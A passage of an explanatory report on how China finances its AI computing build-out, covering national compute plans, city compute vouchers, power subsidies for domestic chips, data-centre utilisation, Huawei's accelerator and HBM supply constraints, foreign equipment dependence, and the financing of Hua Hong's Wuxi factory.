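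The government had not approved the draft when Bloomberg reported it, so the amount, the 80 percent minimum and the operators' role could still change. On 18 June, NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive part in building the network, while the government coordinated and guided, according to China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). She also described unsolved problems, including that planners had not fully coordinated data centres with the electricity grid and that the technology for moving work between data centres needed a breakthrough.

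At the end of July the NDRC was still writing detailed plans for computing and five other national networks, including water, power and logistics. No final version of the computing plan seems to be public. In September, however, the central bank allowed policy banks to use its cheap loans to finance computing networks.

*“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (Liu, 2026) reports an estimate that building China's computing network will add 4 trillion yuan of direct investment during the 15th Five-Year Plan. An NDRC spokesman attributed the estimate to unnamed institutions and said the construction would leave huge room for private investment. The figure is a forecast of total public and private spending, not a government budget.

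| Amount, 2026–2030 (trillion yuan) | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | A state-led national network of AI data centres | Draft reported in June 2026 |
| 4 | New direct investment in computing networks, including private money | Estimate cited by the NDRC in July 2026 |
| 3.8 | All information infrastructure, including communications networks | Industry ministry plan published in September 2026 |

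(The draft's five years may not match the calendar years in the other two rows exactly.)

### The 2030 target

In September 2026 China's industry ministry set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). The country had 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, 177 percent more than a year earlier. It also had 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each, and the ministry wants some future sites to have at least 100,000.

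Meeting the target would multiply capacity by about four and a half, but China could do it without building faster than it does now. The NDRC counted 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March and more than 2,450 at the end of July, an average increase of 142 a month. To reach 9,800 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 139 a month. Annual percentage growth would slow sharply, to roughly 40 percent.

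Keeping up this pace for more than four years could still be difficult. Some of today's chips will wear out or become obsolete before 2030, and the NDRC's count covers a period when Chinese companies could still buy some of Nvidia's better products. James (2026) warned in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that limited domestic chip production could delay even the 2028 date for connecting the network.

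The ministry's plan also calls for data centres that suit Chinese AI chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), but the published summaries do not repeat the draft's 80 percent minimum.

### How a compute voucher works

Most start-ups cannot afford their own cluster of accelerators, so they rent time on someone else's. With a compute voucher, a local government covers part of that rent. Often the company signs a contract with a provider and pays the bill first, then applies to the city for a partial refund with proof of what it spent.

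Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for compute vouchers in 2025. The terms appear in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Any organisation that rents AI computing power can apply, and the city covers up to 30 percent of the rent. Smaller budgets reimburse companies for up to half of a contract to use another firm's AI model and up to 30 percent of a contract to buy training data, with a limit of 5 million yuan in each case.

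The city's summary sets no such limit for ordinary compute vouchers. Firms in designated "AI towns" can receive vouchers worth up to 1 million yuan each for computing, models and data. The summary mentions no higher rate for companies that rent Chinese chips, so the vouchers alone give start-ups no reason to prefer Huawei to Nvidia.

Shenzhen's more generous scheme offers 500 million yuan a year and covers up to 50 percent of the bill, or 60 percent for start-ups. Beijing's city government committed 100 million yuan a year to firms that provide services based on large AI models, according to Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*.

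Beijing E-Town, a development zone, has also tried to remove the wait for a refund. In July 2026 it opened a platform where local companies receive a subsidy of up to 65 percent of the price when they buy access to AI models (Beijing E-Town, 2026). The system checks a company's credit and other records automatically, so the company doesn't have to pay in advance or sign a separate agreement. These vouchers cover the use of finished models, and the zone said its compute vouchers would follow.

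The instant discount could matter a lot to a start-up, which might run out of cash while waiting for a refund of 3 million yuan.

### One start-up's bill

Suppose a start-up needs to rent 10 million yuan worth of computing power over a year to train a model. The table shows what it would pay in each city if it received the highest subsidy rate available there.

| Scheme | Voucher (million yuan) | Start-up pays (million yuan) |
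|---|---|---|
| No voucher | 0 | 10 |
| Shanghai, AI town voucher at its limit | 1 | 9 |
| Shanghai, 30 percent | 3 | 7 |
| Shenzhen, 50 percent | 5 | 5 |
| Shenzhen, start-up rate of 60 percent | 6 | 4 |

With 10 million yuan to spend, the same company could rent about 14.3 million yuan of computing in Shanghai or 25 million in Shenzhen, as long as it could wait for the refund and the city had money left. A difference that large might persuade a start-up's founder to choose Shenzhen.

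The budgets run out quickly, though. Shanghai's 600 million yuan would cover 200 start-ups of this size at 3 million yuan each, and Shenzhen could support 83 a year at 6 million each. The percentages are maximums, and a city with too many applicants can pay a lower rate or turn some away.

Vouchers are also small relative to the market. At a 30 percent subsidy rate, Shanghai's whole voucher budget would help pay for 2 billion yuan of computing rent. Alibaba's cloud division took in 61 billion yuan in the July–September quarter.

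### When does a compute subsidy help?

Qian and colleagues built a mathematical model of a market like the one these cities are subsidising. In it, one company owns a large general-purpose AI model and the computers that run it. Two rival firms pay this provider to retrain, or fine-tune, the AI model on their own data, and then sell the results to customers. The firms must also pay to clean and organise their data. A law firm's old case files, for example, need a lot of preparation before an AI model can learn from them.

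Qian and colleagues then asked whether a compute subsidy raises consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. They found that it does so only when the costs of computing and data preparation are fairly low. When those costs are high, policies that make the two firms compete harder on price work better. Policies that make them compete on quality always help customers.

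In the model, a subsidy that at first does nothing for customers can begin to help them as better chips make computing cheaper. In some cases the provider and the two firms also earn more.

This result is a reason for caution about China's vouchers. Chinese companies face export controls and, according to Alibaba, rising prices for chip components, so they may be closer to the high-cost case, in which the subsidy fails to help customers. However, many of the start-ups that claim vouchers want to train their own models. Training costs far more than fine-tuning, and Qian and colleagues' model does not cover it.

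Consumer surplus is also different from a return on the city's money. Shanghai might judge its vouchers by the jobs and taxes that AI companies bring, even if customers elsewhere gain nothing. Some of that benefit is not a gain for China as a whole, because a start-up that moves from Hangzhou to Shanghai for a voucher brings jobs and taxes that Hangzhou loses.

### Cheap electricity for Chinese chips

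Unlike Shanghai's vouchers, the electricity subsidies favour domestic chips. Only data centres that use Chinese chips qualify, according to Semafor. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments had increased subsidies that cut the power bills of some of China's largest data centres by up to half. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) quotes the report as saying that technology companies had complained to regulators about the cost of running chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Most of these chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work.

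The power bill is higher with Huawei's systems because they use more power for each calculation than Nvidia's. One Huawei chip is slower than one of Nvidia's best, so Huawei compensates by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's NVL72.

Suppose a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Nvidia chips uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. Wind and solar power there costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), so the annual bill would be 35 million yuan. If Chinese chips needed 50 percent more electricity for the same work, the bill would rise to 52.5 million. A half-price subsidy would cut that to about 26 million, less than the bill with Nvidia chips.

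With electricity at half price, Chinese chips could use up to twice as much power as Nvidia's before their electricity bill was higher. The subsidy does not cover the other costs of a less efficient system, such as extra chips, cooling equipment and floor space. Local governments also have to fund it every year, and many are short of money.

Beijing's ban on certain Nvidia chips in September 2025 pushed some companies into using less efficient Chinese chips. The subsidies came after the ban, so local governments were partly repaying Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent for a cost that the central government had imposed on them. The subsidies may be a sensible use of money for a country that expects to lose access to foreign chips anyway. The equipment and electricity are Chinese, and the whole subsidy stays in yuan.

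Trivium regards abundant electricity as one of China's few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure. It spares Huawei some of the engineering problems that limited power creates for Nvidia. But cheap power only helps once the chips exist, and Trivium expects construction to speed up when China solves its chip supply problems.

### Are the data centres standing idle?

Since 2022 Beijing's East Data, West Computing programme has encouraged companies to move computing work from the crowded east of the country to western regions with cheap land and power. ServerNews reported in September 2026 that the programme had not fully succeeded, with some data centres idle and their owners struggling to sell the capacity. The report gave no figure for the unused capacity.

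A manager at a subsidiary of the supercomputer maker Sugon, which runs part of the national network and operates a large site in Zhengzhou, told Xinhua that sharing work between data centres had raised the use of its network from under 50 percent to full capacity. Sugon was promoting the system that it says brought about this increase, so it had a reason to understate earlier use and overstate current use.

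China Mobile told investors in August 2026 that demand for computing power exceeded supply, according to TMTPost's *中国移动上半年资本开支610亿元，算力投入大幅加码、通信网投入收缩* (2026). China Mobile reported that customers were using more than 90 percent of its AI computing capacity. China Unicom reported a rate of more than 74 percent, though this seems to refer to server space rather than chips.

Both accounts can be true. Xinhua reports that Chinese AI models were processing 140 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day in March 2026, more than 1,000 times as many as two years earlier, so a site that had no customers in 2024 may be full now. Location also matters, because chatbot users in Shanghai may notice the delay if the data centre is far away. The NDRC says new cables have cut the delay between the main computing hubs to under 20 milliseconds, which should make distant data centres usable for more kinds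 of work.

The type of chip matters at least as much. Local governments and companies often built data centres separately, with different equipment, and Xinhua describes the result as isolated "islands" of computing power. A country can have idle data centres and still be short of computing power, because training a large model takes thousands of matching accelerators in one place. A company can't easily use 200 old chips in each of 50 towns instead, even if all 10,000 are idle.

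Connecting isolated data centres helps with smaller computing jobs. By July 2026 a national monitoring system covered about 70 percent of the country's AI computing power. In September the industry ministry announced that coordinated monitoring now covered the whole country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Officials can now see more of the spare capacity, but they still have to persuade customers to use it.

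High utilisation figures can overstate how much useful work the computers are doing. A provider may count a chip as in use because a customer has rented it, even if it sits waiting for data much of the day. Vouchers could make this worse, since a company that pays only 40 percent of the rent has less reason to return machines it doesn't need.

### Do vouchers lead to more chips?

The main objection to vouchers is that they change who uses computing power without adding any. Suppose every accelerator in Shanghai is already busy and the city gives one start-up a 30 percent refund. The start-up can now offer a provider 14.3 million yuan for machines that used to rent for 10 million and pay only 10 million after the refund. If it outbids another company, the chips train its model instead of the other company's. If many start-ups have vouchers, rents rise, and most of the city's money ends up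 with the companies that own the chips.

The objection is much weaker when machines are idle, because a voucher can then bring in a customer who would otherwise have rented nothing. On the evidence from Sugon and ServerNews, this was probably a good argument for vouchers when cities introduced them. It is a worse argument in late 2026, at least for the better chips, if China Mobile is right about the shortage.

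Supporters can reply that a subsidy works over several years. Higher rents make data centres more profitable to build, and their owners then order more accelerators. A Chinese chip designer with steady orders can reserve production at a fab, hire engineers and improve its software. Its customers also find faults it would have missed. Without guaranteed buyers at home, Huawei and its rivals might never have caught up enough to replace Nvidia.

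The reply is convincing about guaranteed demand but less so about vouchers. Shanghai's vouchers do not require Chinese chips, and a city can cut its budget the following year, so a chip designer is unlikely to book a fab's production because of them. Purchases by the operators are a much firmer guarantee of demand. According to a headline carried with C114's article, one China Mobile order for Huawei systems with more than 10,000 accelerators cost 3.35 billion yuan. All 600 million yuan of Shanghai's compute vouchers would pay for less than a fifth of that order.

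Private companies are making even larger commitments to chip suppliers. Tencent's long-term prepayments, deposits and similar assets rose from 24.5 billion yuan at the start of 2026 to 162.9 billion at the end of September, mainly to secure chips and computing power. A Chinese supplier that receives such a payment can use it to buy materials and reserve production before delivering anything, much as it could with a loan from a state bank. But if the fabs are already at full capacity, paying early only moves Tencent ahead of other customers.

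## How much computing capacity has the money produced?

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI accelerators, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also faster, so Epoch puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The main shortage at Chinese chip companies in 2026 was of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They had plenty of money, so a lack of it explains little of the gap.

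### How many accelerators does China make?

Epoch converts different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, an accelerator that began shipping in 2022, so that it can add them up. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers. Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, can do about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. At the extremes of the uncertainty range, Huawei's output reaches at most 6 percent of Nvidia's.

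Epoch works out Huawei's production mainly from its memory supplies. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, matches that memory to the Ascend models that can use it, and divides by the amount each accelerator needs. For the 950PR, which probably uses slower, more plentiful memory, Epoch relies on a reported production target. The last column of the table follows from Epoch's conversion rates and total.

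| Ascend model | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than two fifths of Huawei's computing output in 2026 depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before American export controls took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Each 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, is counted as about 0.8 of an Nvidia H100, more than its successor, the 950. The 910C contains two large pieces of silicon, and TSMC reportedly made many of these pieces. For the 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei made each piece 40 percent smaller.

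The row for Chinese HBM is in doubt. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Without the 240,000 accelerators in that row, Huawei's output would be about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's.

Other published numbers differ mostly because they count different things. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, citing a 2025 Bloomberg report, gives a 2026 target of 600,000, but only for the 910C. Digital Citizen's *China's Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026* gives a possible national total of 5 million, up from 4 million in 2025. Huawei's 1.5 million and the 500,000 in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* account for only 2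 million of that total. The rest must include many smaller chips, or possibly imports. Huxiu reports that one Chinese company has sold nearly 100,000 video-processing chips, and each could count the same as an Ascend in a simple tally.

The gap between individual chips also depends on the measure. In 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch finds that Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit calculations, and expects a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027. But the B300 moves data to and from its memory only twice as fast as the Ascend 950DT, and that speed often matters more when a chatbot is writing an answer.

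Huawei's chips are no longer clearly cheaper than Nvidia's relative to their speed. Epoch assumed prices of about $20,000 for a Huawei 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT.

Huawei's output is still large relative to the growth of China's own computing capacity. Its 2026 production, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would provide about 870 EFLOPS in 16-bit calculations. China's official total has been growing by about 1,700 EFLOPS a year, so Huawei would supply about half of that growth if officials also count 16-bit calculations, as Chinese statistics usually do.

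### SMIC's advanced wafers

SMIC prints the Ascend's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, on wafers 300 millimetres across. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei shares this capacity with Cambricon and other designers, and uses some of it for phone chips.

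Suppose Huawei gets 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950. Each logic die measures about 400 square millimetres, so roughly 143 fit on a wafer. Many will not work, because a single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is e<sup>−DA</sup>, where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area.

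Epoch illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those chips work, the process leaves about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies, which may explain why Huawei chose smaller dies. The 35 percent figure is within the 20 to 40 percent that *China AI Chips*, a blog post by the consultancy ChoZan, reports for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, but this match is weak evidence because yield depends so much on die size.

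At a 35 percent yield, each wafer gives about 50 working dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950 accelerators at two dies each. If a fifth of those fail during packaging, 20 are left. Huawei's 10,000 wafers a month would then produce about 200,000 accelerators, or 2.4 million a year. That is well above its estimated production for 2026, and it would use only a sixth of the advanced capacity forecast for SMIC.

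Wafer supply therefore probably does not limit Huawei, and SemiAnalysis had predicted this. It may limit Huawei's competitors, however. In November 2025 TrendForce relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the authorities were rationing SMIC's output and directing it to Huawei. TrendForce has also warned that the shortage at SMIC could slow Cambricon's growth.

More yuan could raise wafer output somewhat within two years. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (CSIS, 2023) reports that a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment when it switches between older and more advanced chips. If the state covered the lost sales, SMIC could convert some of its lines. Building new advanced lines is harder because they need imported machines that the United States and its allies restrict.

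A higher yield would help as much as new machines. If the share of working dies rose from 35 to 50 percent, the same wafers would produce 43 percent more accelerators. But yield comes largely from practice, and engineers need time to learn even if the state pays for the practice wafers. CSIS credits operating skill, not necessarily extra equipment, for SMIC's progress from simple cryptocurrency-mining chips to phone processors. SMIC had been working on the phone process since at least early 2020, more than three years before Huawei's phone went on sale.

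### Why HBM is the bottleneck

CXMT is the main Chinese company trying to make HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect it to use 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. They also estimate that 35 percent of the memory dies work and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, so about a quarter of the memory is usable.

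A 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory needs four stacks of eight dies each. If each memory die measures 120 square millimetres, about 530 fit on an HBM wafer and 185 of them work, enough for 23 stacks. Sixteen of those stacks survive, enough for four accelerators, or just over three after packaging losses. One logic wafer was enough for 20 accelerators, so Huawei needs about six HBM wafers for every logic wafer.

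| HBM wafers a month | 950DT accelerators a month | Logic wafers needed a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (end of 2025) | 16,000 | 800 |
| 30,000 (end of 2026, forecast) | 97,000 | 4,800 |
| 55,000 (end of 2027, forecast) | 178,000 | 8,800 |

In this example Huawei has enough logic dies for 200,000 accelerators a month. At the end of 2026 it could finish only 97,000 of them as 950DTs, even if it received all of CXMT's HBM. It could store the remaining logic dies or put them into 950PRs, which use slower memory. Buying another 10,000 wafers from SMIC would not increase 950DT output, because the HBM supply limits it.

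Multiplying 97,000 by 12 would overstate China's production for 2026, because CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers only at the end of the year and Epoch allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished accelerator. These two adjustments cut Epoch's estimate of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

AI chip prices rise when buyers have more money but the supply of memory is fixed. China Economic Review reports that Huawei's price for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. A larger state budget for buying AI chips would mostly have pushed prices up further.

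Giving the money to CXMT wouldn't necessarily help either. The company had revenue of $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of about 70 percent. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary DRAM earns it more than HBM does and yields more than three times as much memory per wafer. CXMT planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan from its Shanghai listing on production lines and research, but its prospectus did not mention HBM. It might use another state investment to make more memory for phones.

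Beijing could order CXMT to make more HBM or compensate it for the profit it would lose by doing so. CXMT should have a total capacity of about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If it moved another 30,000 to HBM, its HBM output would double and its output of ordinary memory would fall by about 9 percent. The switch would need no new factory, and the lost output would be a modest sacrifice for a government that badly wants accelerators.

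Memory dies can crack or warp when stacked, and Wang and colleagues believe CXMT still struggles to produce even eight-die stacks reliably. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes the delay to technical barriers and requirements to use domestic suppliers, so Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency may be slowing one of the products it most needs. Notebookcheck reports that CXMT has HBM3E, a newer type of high-bandwidth memory, in trial production, but with negligible yields. The same article says CXMT builds the cleanrooms for its fabs in 12 months, about half the usual time. The company could therefore expand quickly once its process works.

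### Packaging and software

More Chinese funding would probably help soonest in packaging. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience in it, and Epoch finds that most of the machines for bonding and aligning stacked chips fall outside American export controls. Better packaging also saves scarce high-bandwidth memory, because a failed package can waste all the memory inside it. If the share of successful packages rose from 80 to 90 percent, Huawei would get 12.5 percent more accelerators from the same memory.

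Huawei is relying on packaging for most of its next performance gains. It plans to double accelerator performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. The rest of the gain has to come mainly from larger dies or more dies in each package. In September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of the 960 forward by nine months, as Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, but the company admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

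Software determines how much of an accelerator's theoretical speed a customer can use. In tests that Epoch cites, the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running AI models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software platform, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

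Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Chinese chips have made more progress at it. DeepSeek runs its later V4 model on Ascend chips in its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Moving a model to Ascend takes one hour, according to a research note summarised by CFi, a Chinese financial site, though the models are not specified.

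The government can pay for programmers and give them free computing time, so more yuan could improve software within two years. But programmers also need demanding customers to find its faults, and many Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia chips when they can. The chip shortage gives the laboratories a reason to work on efficiency. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power after the United States tightened its controls in 2022.

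### What companies reported for the third quarter of 2026

SMIC's third-quarter revenue rose 33.9 percent from a year earlier to $3.19 billion, according to ifeng's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 22.0 to 29.9 percent. SMIC sold 21.4 percent more wafers and received about 11 percent more revenue for each. Its fabs ran at 97.3 percent of capacity, which spread heavy depreciation costs over more wafers.

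These results show strong demand for Chinese chips but reveal little about accelerators, which SMIC does not report separately. Consumer electronics brought in 40.6 percent of its wafer revenue. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credits AI-related demand for the unexpectedly high sales, but the products he names are power, specialty memory and controller chips (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). An AI data centre needs many such chips, and SMIC can make them on older equipment.

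CXMT took 9 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter, up from 5 percent a year earlier but down from 10 percent in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint figures reported by Huxiu. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together took 88 percent. Ordinary memory brought in about 99 percent of CXMT's revenue in 2025 and almost none came from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips, so China could still be short of memory for AI even if CXMT thrives.

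AI chip designers grew much faster than SMIC. Five designers listed in mainland China increased their combined revenue by 98 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to a China Merchants Securities note, and most designers kept gross margins of about 50 percent. CFi reported that Cambricon's revenue rose by 107 percent. Its revenue was 4.6 billion yuan in the same period of 2025, so the 2026 figure must be about 9.5 billion. At such margins, the successful designers can fund much of their own growth, and they need wafers and HBM more than another state investor.

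### What did the subsidies achieve?

The clearest result of state funding is higher chip output. CXMT, which Hefei backed when private investors would not, should have almost as much wafer capacity as Micron by the end of 2026. China probably would not have a DRAM maker of that size without public money.

There is less evidence that the money made CXMT efficient. Wang and colleagues estimate that it spends over 30 percent more than its three large competitors to make the same amount of DDR5, the current standard memory for computers. In the first quarter of 2026 its shipments rose only 11 percent while its prices rose about 57 percent. The memory shortage therefore explains most of its sudden profits, which would be much harder to sustain if prices fell.

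CXMT has also become better at developing technology, though it started from other companies' work. It licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, from the firm that later bought them. It also hired engineers with experience in Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and state money paid for the years they spent turning old designs into new ones. In September 2026 it announced mass production of its fifth-generation process, which by its own figures fits at least 50 percent more dies on a wafer than the fourth.

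It is hard to tell how much of the industry's growth came from subsidies. China's largest chip makers all have state shareholders, so researchers have no similar companies without state money to compare them with. American export controls also pushed customers towards Chinese chips in the same years.

Such restrictions may change behaviour by themselves. Jin and colleagues compared Chinese and American software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around major American policy announcements. After the announcements, developers copied the average Chinese language-model project 0.143 more times a week, and the average American project 0.012 more times. This is a correlation, and it concerns software. Still, if chip buyers reacted similarly, Huawei and Cambricon would have gained many of their customers even with smaller subsidies.

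Some defenders of the programme would judge it by whether China can keep making chips after foreign suppliers have cut it off, rather than by profit or efficiency. According to CSIS, self-sufficiency in chips has been a top national security priority for China since 2018, when the United States imposed export controls on the telecoms company ZTE. Governments do not expect an air force to make a profit, and Beijing may see its fabs in the same way.

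That is a reasonable goal, but the programme can still fail to reach it. HSMC, the failed factory in Wuhan, produced neither profit nor chips. A security programme should also be judged by what China can make without foreign supplies, and that record is mixed. The Ascend chips for which Huawei could get Chinese memory in 2026 equal about 500,000 H100s, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Only about a quarter of these would have HBM, and Chinese companies may not be able to supply even that. SMIC also makes the logic dies largely with imported machines.

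China has far too little computing capacity to match the American AI companies, but it could break an agreement like the one drafted by Scher and colleagues without making any more chips. That draft would forbid AI training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 950DTs could reach that limit in about 12 days, even at a fifth of its theoretical speed, and China already has 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each.

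## What must China still buy abroad, and could it pay without dollars?

Chinese chip companies can raise almost any amount of yuan at home, but only foreign companies make some of what they need. China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025. Published estimates of the share that goes to Chinese toolmakers range from about a fifth to a little over a third, which would leave roughly $32 billion to $39 billion for foreign ones. China's exports earned about $3.8 trillion in the same year, so it can easily afford this. Whether it could still buy the equipment under American sanctions depends on which currencies the sellers accept and whether they would sell at all.

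### What Chinese companies still import

Lithography machines are the hardest item to replace. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed the sale. Chinese fabs buy its older deep ultraviolet machines, and some use them to make advanced chips by printing each layer several times. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the American export controls of December 2024, found that the average price of lithography systems imported into China rose by more than 200 percent between early 2022 and early 2024. ASML's worldwide average price for comparable machines rose only about 20 percent; the increase was larger in China because fabs there were buying better machines while they were still allowed to.

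Chinese companies do better in etching, which cuts patterns into the wafer, and deposition, which adds thin films to it. By late 2024, the combined sales of China's five largest listed toolmakers had grown at an annual rate of at least 30 percent for nine quarters in a row. But Rhodium Group judged the best of them, NAURA and AMEC, to be well behind foreign competitors in advanced tools.

A fab's existing machines also need calibration and replacement parts for as long as they run, usually from the original maker. American officials hoped that without this support, the share of working chips produced at China's advanced fabs would fall critically low. A fab that stockpiles machines can therefore keep producing for some time, but it will usually still depend on their makers.

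Materials and software cost much less than machines, but fabs and chip designers can't work without them. Japanese firms dominate advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive liquids used in lithography. Most Chinese chip designers use software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. In May 2025 Washington required these companies to get a licence to sell it to China, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later. The Big Fund holds stakes in Empyrean and Primarius to help provide an alternative.

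| Purchase | Size | Chinese suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|
| All chipmaking equipment | $49.3 billion in 2025 | About 20 to 35 percent |
| Lithography machines | About €8 billion from ASML in 2025 | Close to zero for advanced chips |
| Chipmaking materials | About $13.5 billion in 2024 | Low for advanced photoresists, higher for common chemicals |
| Design software | About $1 billion from Synopsys in 2024 | Under 30 percent |
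| HBM for Huawei's accelerators | Enough for 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | At most about a quarter |
| AI accelerators | No reliable total in dollars | At most about two thirds in early 2026 |

The HBM row is based on Epoch AI's estimates, which may be too high for Chinese makers. The accelerator row is based on the assumption that Chinese companies made everything outside Nvidia's 34 percent of the market. Huawei alone had 28 percent, according to IDC figures reported by CNFOL, and Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44 percent in a year. Chinese companies also rent foreign accelerators in data centres outside China, but no public total of their spending seems to exist.

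These figures exclude spare parts and servicing because few companies publish them by country. They also exclude foreign components in Chinese tools. If a Chinese etching machine contains an imported pump and valves, the fab pays for the machine in yuan, but the toolmaker still needs foreign currency for those parts.

### One factory's accounts

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chip maker, is building a third factory for 12-inch wafers in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai. The project will cost $6.95 billion, according to Huang (2026), in *为了“把握半导体行业发展机遇” ！56亿元募资改道无锡三期，华虹宏力加码12英寸特色工艺*. Shareholders are providing $4.17 billion and lenders the other $2.78 billion. The factory should open in December 2027 and make about 55,000 wafers a month.

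It will not make AI accelerators. Hua Hong specialises in using older processes to make chips that manage power, store small programs or handle analogue signals. AI data centres need these chips too.

Chen (2026), in *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期 建12英寸特色工艺晶圆产线*, lists what each shareholder agreed to pay, all of it in cash.

| Shareholder | Contribution ($ million) | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong | 1,042.5 | 25 |
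| Its wholly owned Shanghai subsidiary | 1,084.2 | 26 |
| Wuxi Xihong Guoxin Phase II, a city investment company | 834.0 | 20 |
| Huaxin Dingxin, a Big Fund phase III sub-fund | 625.5 | 15 |
| China Development Bank's policy financial instrument company | 583.8 | 14 |

Hua Hong could not easily have paid for this alone. Its revenue was a record $717.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to its results announcement, and the factory costs almost ten times that. Hua Hong will take 5.56 billion yuan of its contribution from money left from its 2023 share sale in Shanghai. That is about $820 million at 6.75 yuan to the dollar, or almost two fifths of what Hua Hong and its subsidiary must contribute together.

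The policy bank's stake partly resembles a loan. Zhitong Finance's *Huahong Hongli (01347) entered into a joint venture investment agreement* (2026) reports that Hua Hong's Shanghai subsidiary gave the China Development Bank company a right of redemption over its shares. If the right works as usual, the bank can make the subsidiary buy it out. Counting the stake as debt would bring the project's total debt to $3.36 billion, or 48 percent of its cost.

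### Why a yuan-financed factory has dollar capital

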